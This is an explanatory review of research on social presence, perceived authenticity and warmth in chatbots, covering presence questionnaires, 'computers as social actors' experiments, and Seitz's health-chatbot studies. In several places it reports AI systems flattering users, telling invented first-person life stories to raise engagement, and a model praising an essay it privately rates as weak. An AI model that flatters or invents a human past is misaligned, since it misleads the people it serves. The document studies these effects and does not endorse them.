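# Social presence and authenticity in conversational AI: when supportive replies help and when they seem fake

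## What social presence, authenticity and realism mean, and how they are measured

Social presence is the sense of being with another social being during mediated communication. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1970s to compare telephones and video links with meetings in person. Researchers have since applied it to conversational AI, which is software that converses in text or speech, such as chatbots, voice assistants and companion apps. Supportive replies, which comfort, encourage, validate or offer help, tend to strengthen the feeling that someone is there. But they can also seem scripted or insincere, and they are not always what a real person would have said. One of these reactions can increase while another decreases, so it matters which one a study measured.

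Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a company rejected her after the final interview for a job she badly wanted. In a warm reply, the chatbot might say, "I'm so sorry. You worked hard for this, and it hurts to get so close." In a neutral reply, it might say that many candidates fail at the last round and that some firms accept a new application the following year. In a frank reply, it might say that she probably lost the job on the budget questions, judging by the practice answers she shared the day before, and that she should work on those first.

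A researcher who asks her whether it felt as though someone was there is measuring social presence. The warm reply would probably score well, and the frank one might too, because it draws on what she said yesterday and so suggests attention. Perceived authenticity is her judgement that the AI is sincere and isn't faking an identity, a feeling or an opinion to please her. "It hurts" may seem fake coming from software, while the neutral reply contains no pretence. Realism is how closely the reply resembles what a real person in that role and situation would say. A friend would probably start with sympathy, while a careers adviser might go straight to the budget questions. Engagement covers enjoyment, continued use and mental effort, which don't always occur together. She might chat for half an hour after the warm reply, or close the window after the frank one and spend the evening working on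 budgets.

### From the medium to the other party

In *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976), John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie defined social presence as "the degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the resulting salience of the relationship. It had two components: intimacy, a feeling of connection, and immediacy, the psychological distance between the speakers. Faces, voices, gestures and physical appearance convey both, and some media transmit more of these cues than others. They therefore called social presence a "quality of the medium itself", as Oh, Bailenson and Welch recount in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (2018). On this view, text ranks near the bottom of media for social presence, and a text chatbot should have little of it.

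Later writers treated social presence as something the user experiences rather than a property of the equipment. Gunawardena (1995), in *Social Presence Theory and Implications for Interaction and Collaborative Learning*, used two studies of students in computer conferences to examine whether presence is largely an attribute of the medium. She argued that it is subjective but depends on objective qualities of the medium. Biocca and Harms (2004), in *Measurement of Social Presence*, described it as the degree to which a user feels that another human being "or intelligence" is accessible through the medium. Lee (2004), in *Presence, Explicated*, defined presence in general as "a psychological state in which virtual objects are experienced as actual objects", whether through the senses or not. Social presence is the same state with social actors in place of objects.

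Neither of these last two definitions requires the other party to be human, so both apply easily to AI. (A related research tradition, computers as social actors, holds that people apply social habits to machines.) The definitions also don't require the user to be right about who or what they are talking to. They describe the user's experience, so a high presence score doesn't show whether anyone was there.

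The evidence mostly favours the perceptual account, but it also gives the older one substantial support. Oh and colleagues reviewed 233 findings from 152 studies and found that text usually produced less social presence than voice or video when people had the same amount of time. However, only four of nine comparisons found that adding video to audio raised social presence, and only two of ten found that immersive virtual reality produced more of it than a less immersive set-up such as a desktop screen. The reviewers suggest there is a threshold beyond which a richer medium does not automatically increase social presence.

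Joseph Walther, a communication scholar, proposed social information processing theory to explain how people can reach that threshold through text. According to the theory, people adapt by putting into words what a face or tone of voice would otherwise convey, and by reading more into the words they receive. Intimacy takes longer to develop because text offers fewer cues at a time, but it can eventually reach the level of a conversation in person. Walther later argued that intimacy can even exceed that level in text, since writers choose which sides of themselves to show (the "hyperpersonal" model).

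Two experiments in the review fit Walther's point about time. In one, people who discussed a news article by computer for 20 minutes felt less presence than people who talked face to face. In the other, students who took a seminar series online for two months felt as much presence as those who attended in person. The two studies also differed in other ways, so time may not be the whole explanation. Walther was writing about pairs of people who both adapt, whereas a chatbot user may have to do all of the imagining. Still, users of ELIZA, a crude text program from the 1960s, responded to it much as they would to a person, so people seem to need little help with the imagining.

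### What the questionnaires ask

Most studies measure social presence by asking people to agree or disagree with statements after a conversation. One common questionnaire is the Networked Minds inventory. In *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, Harms and Biocca (2004) started with 88 candidate statements, discarded the confusing and redundant ones, and wrote a matching version of each remaining statement so that the questionnaire covered both the respondent and their partner. After testing 100 statements on 240 students, they kept 36, in six groups of six.

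Items such as "I noticed (my partner)" and "(My partner's) presence was obvious to me" measure co-presence, the sense of not being alone and of mutual awareness. Another group measures attention and includes the reverse-scored item "I did not receive (my partner's) full attention". The remaining groups cover understanding of messages, understanding of feelings, and how much each side's emotions and behaviour depend on the other's. A comforting reply could raise the score on "(My partner) could tell how I felt", an item about understanding feelings, without changing the score on "I noticed (my partner)".

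In the same experiment, each student spent five minutes getting to know a stranger, who was in fact working for the researchers, either in person, by instant messenger or by video call. Co-presence averaged 5.11 out of 7 in person and 4.51 through a computer, with almost no difference between text (4.50) and video (4.53). Text scored higher than video on two of the six groups of questions. One was understanding of messages, and the paper labels the other inconsistently. Harms and Biocca had expected video to score higher. They concluded that either the questionnaire isn't sensitive enough to distinguish between media or the theory's prediction is wrong, but their data don't show which.

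A mean on a seven-point scale is useful for comparing groups within one experiment. The gap of 0.6 between in-person and computer conversations is substantial, at about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the condition probably caused it, since the researchers assigned students to conditions at random. A single mean is much harder to interpret. In-person partners averaged only 5.11 on statements as easy to agree with as "I noticed (my partner)", so a chatbot's score of 5 does not mean it seemed five sevenths as present as a person. A mean of 4.5 could come from a group who all gave mildly positive answers, or from one in which half felt a strong presence and half felt almost none. The steps on the scale also may not be equal in size.

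People can also agree with a statement without quite believing it. Someone can tick "agree" beside "The agent was often aware of me in the room" but say, if pressed, that software is aware of nothing. Scores from different studies are rarely comparable because researchers keep writing new scales. In more than thirty of the studies that Oh and colleagues reviewed, researchers used a measure they had created themselves.

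### Three senses of authenticity

People use "authentic" in at least three ways, and a reply can be authentic in one sense but not in another. In one sense, an AI is authentic if it is true to what it is and does not pose as a person or claim a life it never had. The reply "I'm software, so I haven't been through this myself" is authentic in this sense, whether or not it comforts the user.

Authenticity can also mean sincerity, a match between what a speaker says and the feeling or opinion behind it. This is hard to apply to a machine's expressions of feeling, since people disagree about whether machines have feelings. Its opinions are easier to check, because anyone can observe the mismatch if a model tells a student that an essay is excellent but rates the same essay as weak when a stranger submits it.

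Resemblance to a real person is closer to realism than to sincerity, and either resemblance or sincerity can be present without the other. A call-centre worker who reads regrets from a script is a real person but may not mean them. An AI that plays a hostile landlord so that a trainee social worker can practise may be very realistic, although no one involved thinks it sincere and nobody is deceived. Perceived authenticity, as defined above, covers identity and sincerity, and it is best to leave resemblance out of the definition.

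A cue that accurately reflects what a system is can weaken the feeling of company. In *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), 18 people wearing headsets talked in a virtual café to "Alex", a character that was controlled by a language model and played a childhood friend on a visit. The model took about two seconds to answer. During the pause, Alex did nothing, said "hmm", tapped the table or looked around as if thinking, or had a loading spinner overhead. The thinking gestures made Alex feel more lifelike and socially present than the spinner did, and the spinner lowered perceived humanness. Yet the spinner was the more truthful signal, because it showed that a computer was processing a request, while the gestures suggested a person thinking. With 18 participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the conflict between truthfulness and presence in the design doesn't depend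 on them.

Perceived authenticity has no questionnaire as well established as the Networked Minds inventory, so researchers often have to assemble a few statements for each study. "The assistant meant what it said" would be a reasonable item for sincerity, and "The assistant pretended to be something it is not", scored in reverse, would do for identity. "The assistant felt real" would be a poor item because the researcher could not tell whether a person agreed because they felt a sense of presence, found the wording lifelike, or thought the sympathy was sincere.

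### Warmth and kinds of support

Research on warmth usually starts from the stereotype content model, which the social psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed in 2002. In this model, people judge others on two dimensions. Warmth is how well-intentioned a person or group seems, and competence is how able they seem to act on their intentions. Applied to AI, warmth is the degree to which an agent's manner leads people to infer friendly intent. Exclamation marks and pet names do not guarantee that inference, and users can make it whether or not the software has intentions. Warmth questionnaires based on this model often include the word "sincere", so a study of warmth may also have measured some authenticity unintentionally.

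A supportive reply can offer emotional support, practical help, praise or agreement. To the woman who lost the job, "That's a hard thing to hear after so many weeks" is emotional support, and an offer to redraft her budget answers is practical help. "You interviewed brilliantly" is praise, and "You're right, the panel was biased" is agreement. Praise and agreement make claims that may be false, since she may have interviewed badly and the panel may have been fair. They are therefore particularly prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts or the merits warrant. Emotional support carries less of that risk, since a reply can acknowledge that she is upset without endorsing her account of the panel. The word "validation" is ambiguous because it can mean either that her anger is understandable or that it is justified.

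Studies do not always say which kind of support they tested. Oh and colleagues list an experiment in which supportive feedback raised social presence among people playing a hula-hoop game on a Nintendo Wii. Encouragement during exercise is a kind of support, but it is quite different from comfort after bad news.

### Presence without liking

A stronger sense of presence does not always make people like an agent more, and an audio experiment gives a fairly clear example. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (Cheng, Bloch and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people hold four three-minute conversations with a voice agent about topics such as a favourite holiday or a recent book. The researchers varied two features. The voice either had no particular location, as in an ordinary phone call, or came from a specific spot in the room that moved as the "agent" walked about. The agent was also either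 silent between words or accompanied by the sounds of a body: footsteps, rustling clothes, typing, a glass of water being poured, toy blocks clicking together.

Bodily sounds and placing the voice in the room both raised co-presence, meaning that participants agreed more strongly that they and the agent were in the same room. But the bodily sounds made people rate the agent as less likeable and want its company less, and they reduced the number of words exchanged by 20, from an average of about 404. Placing the voice in the room did not lower likeability.

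The interviews explain the difference quite well. Thirteen of the 24 participants said that the agent seemed distracted. One felt it was in the room and "trying to multitask", and another described a sense of disrespect. Once they had accepted the agent as company, participants seem to have judged it as they would a person, and it is rude for a person to fiddle with toy blocks while someone tells them about a holiday. The agent had no control over the sounds, which came from a recording that ran independently of the conversation.

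The sounds also raised co-presence scores on the presence questionnaire but lowered scores for attention and for understanding of messages. Scores on the two groups of items about emotion did not change. The sounds could therefore be said to increase or reduce social presence, depending on which items are counted. The participants were all aged 18 to 34 and came from one university community, and the drop in words was small (p = 0.04), so the effect on engagement is the least certain of these results. The drop in attention scores was much clearer.

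Research on appearance has produced more confusing results. An experiment by Kristine Nowak and Frank Biocca (2003) is usually cited for the idea that a less human-looking partner can create more presence. Participants got to know a partner in a virtual room before a supposed scavenger hunt, and the partner had either no image, a rather abstract face or a human-looking one. The abstract face produced more presence than either alternative. Arora and colleagues give the common explanation that a very human appearance creates expectations that the partner's behaviour then fails to meet.

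However, Nowak's (2000) doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same three kinds of image and the same scavenger hunt. In the thesis, the abstract face came last, whereas in 2003 it came first. All 134 students in the thesis heard the same recorded voice read the same script. Their ratings of the partner's copresence averaged 38.8 with the human-looking face, 38.4 with no image and 33.5 with the abstract face, which had little more than eyes and a mouth.

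Misreading the direction of the answer scale in one of the two analyses could produce a mirror image like that. There is a small hint of this in the thesis, where satisfaction with a perfectly polite partner averaged about 18 and totals ran from 10 to 41. That average is oddly low if high numbers meant satisfaction. This explanation is a guess, but until someone checks it, the 2003 result is weak support for the claim that less human-looking agents feel more present.

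The idea of disappointed expectations has better support elsewhere. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues found that copresence was lowest when an agent's looks and behaviour were badly mismatched. In another experiment that Oh and colleagues describe, a more photographic face raised presence only when its eyes also moved realistically, and lowered it when they did not. None of these experiments tested whether a similar mismatch can occur in a text chatbot's words, but it plausibly could, for instance if the chatbot told the woman that it had been worrying about her interview all night and then asked what job she had applied for.

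## The case that warm replies make a machine feel present

The case for warmth rests on the claim that people react socially to anything that talks to them, even when they know it is a machine. If that is right, "I'm so sorry" will comfort the woman who lost the job a little even if she doesn't believe that her chatbot is sorry, and she will probably feel that she has company. Researchers at Stanford University developed the claim in the 1990s, using computers that could do little more than print sentences or play a recorded voice.

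### Why people might be social towards machines

The Stanford researchers Reeves and Nass called their account "computers are social actors". In *The Media Equation* (1996), they argued from evolution that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially really was a person, so people could safely respond without checking. Computers and television arrived far too recently to change that habit. Reeves and Nass describe a congressional hearing where the puppeteer Shari Lewis had her sock puppet, Lamb Chop, give an opinion on television violence. A politician, who surely knew Lamb Chop was a puppet, asked Lewis whether she agreed.

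Simple cues can lead people to treat a computer socially. Many of Reeves and Nass's experiments used simple text and pictures on ordinary equipment. Words seem to be a strong cue, and so does doing a job that people usually do, such as teaching. In response to these cues, people apply rules they learned from dealing with one another, such as returning favours or being polite to someone who asks how well they did. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called this behaviour mindless, a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. They meant that people follow a familiar script and overlook whatever doesn't fit it, in this case the fact that they are dealing with a computer.

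In this account, people respond socially to machines without believing the machines are human. Reeves and Nass used "anthropomorphism" for the mistaken belief that an object is human, and they thought it was rare. People can override the social response, as a frightened cinema-goer can by repeating "it's only a movie", but the effort makes the plot hard to follow and tends to fail when people are tired or busy. If this account is right, reminding users that a chatbot is software should do little to weaken the effect of its warmth.

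In the Stanford group's best-known test, reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then rate its performance. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave more positive ratings, just as people are kinder about a colleague's work when the colleague asks. The result was the same in a second experiment, also with 30 people, in which the computer spoke.

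Nass recalled in *Why I Study Computers to Uncover Social Strategies*, the introduction to a later book, that every participant in a politeness study denied being polite to a computer. Such denials were one reason the researchers compared groups instead of asking people to explain themselves. The evidence for the theory is the difference between the groups, each of which had only about ten people. The denials aren't evidence for it, because people who weren't being polite would say the same thing.

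Other experiments added to the list of rules. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported that even experienced computer users judged a computer's praise of another computer as friendlier and more valid than its praise of itself. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Nass found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one, and that they also worked longer and did better work. This result is useful because the experiment measured what people did, not only what they said.

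### Praise from a computer that cannot judge

Flattery is a harder test, because people can know in advance that the praise means nothing. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a version of Twenty Questions. The computer chose an animal, and the player asked ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what it was. The computer never revealed whether the guess was right. It commented on how good the questions had been and moved on to another animal.

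The experimenters told one group that the comments were accurate and drew on years of research into how people ask questions. They told another group that nobody had written the evaluation software yet, so the comments would be random. Both groups then received the same glowing praise, with words such as "ingenious" and "clever". According to the published abstract, a third group, used for comparison, received "generic" feedback, but in Nass's later account these players just moved on to the next animal.

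People who knew that the praise was random were in a better mood than the comparison group, thought they had played better, enjoyed the interaction more and liked the computer more. Their answers were similar to those of people who thought the praise was real. According to Nass, they considered the flattering computer as smart as the "accurate" one. When he asked whether they had paid attention to the comments, they all said no, and one computer science student added that "only an idiot" would be influenced by them.

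The finding that praise works better than plain feedback is firmer than the finding that random praise works as well as sincere praise. With about 14 people per group, the experiment would miss a difference of three quarters of a standard deviation between the two kinds of praise roughly half the time. The experiment also had no human flatterer, so Fogg and Nass had to compare their results with earlier research on flattery between people. And pleasant words might lift someone's mood without any social rule being involved. That possibility weakens the evidence that people treat the computer as a social partner, though it may not matter to a designer who only wants users to feel better.

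### Sympathy and staying with a task

Nass tried another kind of support, sympathy, when Microsoft asked for help with Clippy, the widely hated animated paper clip in its Office software. He designed a version that asked whether its advice had been useful. If the user clicked "no", Clippy announced that it was angry too and opened an email of complaint to Microsoft. The advice itself was no better than before. Nass reports that all 25 people who tried this version loved it, including one who had hated Clippy and now found him "so supportive". This is weak evidence because there was no comparison group and the new version was also funny.

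Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard compared three ways of responding to frustrated users in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (2002). People used a computer system that frustrated them, then had a short exchange with a program that communicated only through text and buttons. For one group, the program listened, reflected their feelings back and expressed sympathy. For a second group, it ignored their feelings, and for a third, it let them report problems and vent but offered no comfort. Those who received sympathy then chose to keep using the frustrating system longer than either of the other groups.

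Persistence is a stronger measure than a questionnaire because it takes people's time. The venting group's results suggest that venting wasn't enough and that people persisted because of the reply. This shows that sympathy can increase engagement, but staying longer with a system that has just annoyed you isn't obviously good for you. Whoever sells the system may benefit more than the user.

Timothy Bickmore and Picard then asked whether the effects of warmth would last. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005) describes a month-long trial with 101 people who were trying to exercise more. Some talked daily with an animated adviser called Laura, who made small talk, showed empathy and referred back to earlier conversations. Others had a version of Laura that gave the same kind of help without the social behaviour. After four weeks, people liked, trusted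 and respected the sociable version more and were keener to keep working with it, but they did not exercise more than people who had the less sociable version.

In *Engagement vs. Deceit* (2009), Bickmore, Daniel Schulman and Langxuan Yin had a cartoon exercise counsellor tell stories about a human life, either as its own ("I") or as someone else's. The first-person stories were plainly untrue, yet people who heard them used the system more, enjoyed the stories more, and were no more likely to rate the counsellor as dishonest. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest increase in distrust. Still, it is some evidence against the objection, which critics of simulated feeling take up, that users will react badly to a machine that invents a past.

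A machine can also say that it understands without saying that it cares. Bingjie Liu and S. Shyam Sundar tested the two separately in *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018), using a chatbot that gave medical advice about a sensitive personal matter. In one experiment, 158 people read a conversation with the chatbot, and in another, 88 people talked to it. The chatbot expressed sympathy (sorrow for the user), affective empathy (sharing the user's feeling) or cognitive empathy (understanding the feeling), or it gave advice without emotion.

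People preferred sympathy and affective empathy to unemotional advice. A bare statement of understanding had no such clear advantage, although it is arguably the easiest of the three to defend as true when it comes from software. The preference was strongest among people who had at first doubted that machines could have such abilities. This fits the Stanford account quite well, because it suggests that the appeal of warmth does not depend on already believing the machine can feel.

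### Warmth in language models

Early systems used scripts, so their sympathetic replies could easily fail to fit the user's situation. A language model can refer to details of that situation, such as the budget questions, the final interview and the weeks of preparation, so its warm replies have a better chance of fitting. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot in a study of 163 people in Italy, who chatted for eight minutes about whatever they liked. The "relational" version was instructed to be warm, empathetic and human-like. The "non-relational" version kept to facts and avoided emotional language, and the third used the model's default style.

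The relational version seemed more human-like and empathetic than the other two, and people felt closer to it. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) adds that it also gave people a stronger sense of belonging, while the default version performed much like the factual one. Fluent conversation alone therefore didn't produce the full effect; much of it came from the style of reply. But the instructions asked for human-likeness as well as warmth, so it isn't surprising that the chatbot seemed human-like, and the experiment can't show how much warmth alone would have achieved.

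A second experiment, with 158 people, looked at how the closeness develops. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones from the Fast Friends procedure, which psychologists use to bring strangers closer. Personal questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more tended to find the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive tended to feel closer to it. Telari and colleagues think people become close to one another in the same way, when one person reveals something and the other responds with understanding and care. This order is plausible, but only the type of question was randomly assigned, so the experiment shows cause and effect only for the first step, from personal questions to more disclosure. People who already felt close to the chatbot may have judged it more responsive for that reason.

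There is also some evidence that the quality of a response can matter more than who gives it. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on whether the partner was supportive, but not on whether they thought it was human. Folk's thesis, *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?*, which covers four such studies and 1,201 people, found that a highly responsive chatbot was more rewarding than a less responsive person. This is probably the best recent evidence for the position, but the comparison favors the chatbot, since many people can find a friend who responds well to good news.

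Warmth can have an effect even when it appears outside the reply. Some chatbots display a short passage of "thinking" before they answer, and in *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) varied only that passage. Their 234 participants each described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. For five seconds, one group saw an emotionally supportive reflection, such as a stated aim of providing "a safe and supportive environment". Another group saw a reflection about expertise and evidence, and a third saw none. The advice was neutral in tone and generated from the same instructions for everyone.

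| What people rated | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Wanting to talk again (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Showing supportive thinking raised warmth ratings from 4.01 to 4.71 (a little under half a standard deviation) compared with showing no thinking, and it also raised empathy scores. The differences in competence and in wanting to talk again were small enough to be due to chance. People who saw no thinking also had no five-second wait, and some participants said the pause itself made the chatbot seem to be considering their situation. The pause can't explain the whole effect, because supportive thinking scored higher than expert thinking, which had the same pause, on emotional responsiveness (a part of the empathy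 scale). Several people called the chatbot "real" or compared it to a friend, although others said its sympathy felt fake.

A warm manner may also help people complete tasks, though the best recent evidence is not clear-cut. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map using directions from a chatbot. Average satisfaction was about 102 points with a friendly chatbot and 96 with a direct one, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. The success rate was 76% with the friendly version and 62% with the direct one. The abstract reports the gain in success only for women, but the difference between men and women in the effect of style was not significant (p = 0.14).

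The friendly version repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks, while the direct one clarified only when asked. Clearer directions may therefore account for some of the extra success, although Derner and colleagues describe the two versions as differing only in style. Another 158 people, who followed written instructions without a chatbot, did better than both groups. Satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to whether the conversation helped, since frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to find the embassy.

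### How long it lasts and how automatic it is

Most of these encounters were short. The chats in the first Italian experiment took eight minutes, NAVI's users had at most eight minutes with the map, and the whole visible-thinking study took about ten minutes. Bickmore and Picard's month-long study of Laura is the main exception, but animated advisers were unfamiliar to most people at the time. An effect seen on first use may fade as people learn how a chatbot tends to reply.

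Longer studies of companion chatbots don't settle the matter. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, a companion app. On average, users rated its effect on their social interactions at 5.16 on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and those who found it more humanlike reported greater benefits. But the researchers recruited them through a Replika user forum, which presumably included few people who had given up on the app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 183 people to either a companion chatbot or a comparison activity for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on their social lives, but people who wanted connection more tended to see it as more human.

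Feeling supported may also be only part of what people get from company. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review based on research into close relationships, accepts that people find chatbots responsive but notes that chatbots ask little of them in return. This might help explain a 2026 finding reported in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, that first-year students felt less lonely after texting a stranger than after talking to a supportive chatbot.

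Relying on questionnaires is a particular problem for this position. Reeves and Nass warned that people can't report responses they are unaware of. Participants in recent studies readily call a chatbot warm, caring or like a friend, but they could say this without having any mindless reaction. Cox and colleagues asked about warmth and empathy, and Derner and colleagues asked about satisfaction, so neither study measured social presence directly.

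Even the early researchers were unsure of the mechanism. Fogg, in *Persuasive Technology* (2003), called social responses to computers instinctive but conceded that no study had shown exactly how computers trigger them. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), gave people identical scripted replies, telling some that the replies came from a person and others that they came from a program. People who thought they were talking to a person did far more to build a relationship. A wholly automatic social response should not have depended so much on what people believed.

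Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original politeness experiment directly in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023) and found that people were no longer polite to the machine. She suggests that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new, in which case chatbots could lose the effect as people get used to them. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI's advantage in creating closeness appeared only when people thought they were talking to a human. Folk and colleagues' participants, by contrast, responded to support equally well whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. In recent studies, people still respond socially to what they know is a machine, and warm wording strengthens the response. But these studies give much less support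 to the older claim that the response is automatic and happens regardless of what people know.

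## The case that sympathy from a machine seems fake

Saying that you feel something implies that you can feel it. When a friend tells the woman who lost the job "I'm so sorry", the friend may or may not mean it. When a chatbot writes the same words, most people assume there is no feeling behind them, so they can seem like pretence however kindly they are phrased. Klein, Moon and Picard built a sympathetic program that kept frustrated people using an annoying system for longer, but even they thought expressions of feeling were perhaps the most problematic part of the idea, since "the computer is incapable of truly feeling anything the user might feel". Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, quotes that remark and tests whether users share the worry.

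The Stanford account implies that sympathy from a machine mostly shouldn't seem fake, because people respond to social cues without thinking about what a machine is. If the critics are right, people should respond less well to the same sympathetic sentence when it comes from software than from a person.

### Thinking without feeling

The critics' best psychological support is mind perception theory, which concerns the mental abilities people attribute to others. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked online volunteers to compare 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a family dog, a frog, God, a dead woman and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked a single question, such as which character was more able to feel pain, and the volunteers completed 2,399 surveys.

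The researchers then looked for mental abilities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found that 18 abilities reduced to two dimensions, which they called Experience and Agency. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, joy and six others, while Agency covers planning, memory, self-control, thought and three others. A character can rank high on one and low on the other. God, for example, was rated as having much Agency but little Experience. Theriault and Young (2014) similarly describe the typical view of a robot as something that can form complex goals but is less able to feel pain or fear.

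If people see chatbots this way, a chatbot that says "I feel sorry for you" is claiming an ability they think it lacks. An offer to look up when the woman can reapply needs only memory and planning, so it should be easier to believe. Recognising emotions fell under Agency in the survey, so the theory also predicts that "I can see that you're upset" should seem more honest from a machine than "I'm upset for you". But the volunteers were judging Kismet in the 2000s, and people may give a different ranking to a chatbot that writes fluently about grief.

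### Put-on smiles

People also object to feigned feeling in one another. Researchers who study service work call it "surface acting" when someone displays an emotion they don't feel, as a waiter does when smiling at a rude customer. Customers can often tell, and they tend to be less satisfied when they can. Seitz cites three studies for this, including Grandey, Fisk and colleagues (2005), *Is "service with a smile" enough?*, and Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues (2006), *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* In the 2006 study, 223 consumers dealt with actors who played service employees, and the researchers treated the amount of positive emotion and its authenticity as separate influences.

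False smiles are an imperfect parallel to sympathy from a chatbot. A false smile differs physically from a real one, for instance in its timing and in the muscles around the eyes, but "I am sorry to hear that" looks the same on a screen whether or not anyone is sorry. A user who finds the sentence fake must rely largely on their beliefs about the speaker or on how well the sentence fits the conversation.

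### Seitz's health chatbots

Seitz asked 355 people (average age 26) to imagine chest pain that spread to the arms and got worse with breathing and movement. They described the symptoms to a health chatbot, clicking buttons where possible. The chatbot followed a fixed script and ended by listing three possible causes: muscular tension (7 in 10 patients), a spinal problem (2 in 10) and a heart attack (fewer than 1 in 10).

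Everyone had the same conversation apart from three or four added messages. One group read "empathetic" messages such as "I can well understand your concerns". Another read sympathetic ones such as "I feel sorry for you", and a third read offers of help such as "I will give my best to help you". The fourth group got none. Participants then rated the chatbot's warmth and authenticity on seven-point scales. For authenticity, they rated, among other things, whether it had tried to pretend to be something it was not and whether it was "play-acting just to please patients".

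Seitz then ran the experiment again with a chatbot that had a name and a photograph, and once more with a human physician.

| Messages added | Chatbot: warmth | Chatbot: authenticity | Chatbot with name and photo: warmth | Chatbot with name and photo: authenticity | Physician: warmth | Physician: authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Offers of help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |
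| Empathetic | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Sympathetic | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |

In the first experiment, all three kinds of message made the chatbot seem warmer but less authentic than the plain version. Empathetic messages lowered its authenticity score by about a full point, more than they raised its warmth score. Offers of help lowered authenticity by only about half a point, though Seitz had expected no drop. Even the lowest authenticity score, 4.42, was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not, on average, think the chatbot was a fraud.

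Seitz used a statistical model to estimate what these changes meant for people's intention to use the chatbot again. In the model, warmth and authenticity each affect trust, and trust affects intention. For the empathetic chatbot, the calculation for warmth is:

0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87 = +0.21

The messages raised warmth by 0.68 points. Each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each point of trust with 0.87 points more intention. The calculation for authenticity is:

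−1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87 = −0.25

The gain and the loss almost cancel. Warmth and authenticity also had small direct links with intention (0.16 and 0.09 per point), which nearly cancel too. So the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the chatbot or wanted to use it. A company that measured only intention to use might conclude that sympathy made no difference, even though people noticed it and reacted to it in two opposite ways.

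Some parts of this explanation are better supported than others. Seitz randomly assigned the messages, so they caused the changes in perceived warmth and authenticity. The links from those ratings to trust and intention are only correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and someone who likes health chatbots in general may give high marks throughout. When Seitz adjusted for general attitudes and for how risky the symptoms seemed, the warmth route shrank to about +0.09 and the authenticity route to about −0.12. The two still roughly cancel out, but each is less than half its former size.

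#### A chatbot with a face

Seitz wondered whether sympathy had seemed out of place because the first chatbot looked so obviously like software. In the second experiment, with 345 people, the chatbot was called Jan and had a photograph of a male physician. Empathetic and sympathetic messages still lowered authenticity ratings, by 0.78 and 0.75 points respectively, but offers of help no longer lowered them significantly.

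The table suggests that the authenticity gap between the helpful and plain chatbots was smaller in the second experiment because the plain chatbot scored lower, not because a human face made the offer of help believable. The plain chatbot scored 5.45 in the first experiment and 4.97 in the second, while the helpful chatbot's score hardly differed (4.90 and 4.82). Seitz combined the two experiments and found no significant evidence that the name and photograph had changed the effect of the messages. Overall, the chatbots with a human identity did seem warmer (4.90 against 4.72) and less authentic (4.54 against 4.82). This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because the samples were separate, but it suggests that giving a chatbot a human identity may have the same mixed effect as having it express feelings.

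#### The same words from a physician

To test whether stock phrases of sympathy seem insincere whoever uses them, Seitz showed 361 people a seven-minute video of a text conversation between a patient and someone the viewers believed was a physician. The added messages, almost the same as before, made the physician seem warmer and had no significant effect on authenticity. The phrases evidently seemed less authentic only when people thought software had produced them.

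This is the paper's strongest evidence for the critics. The comparison isn't perfect, because these participants watched someone else's conversation instead of having their own, and because the physician took time to reply and gave only one diagnosis. Seitz also excluded 61 people who thought the physician was a chatbot.

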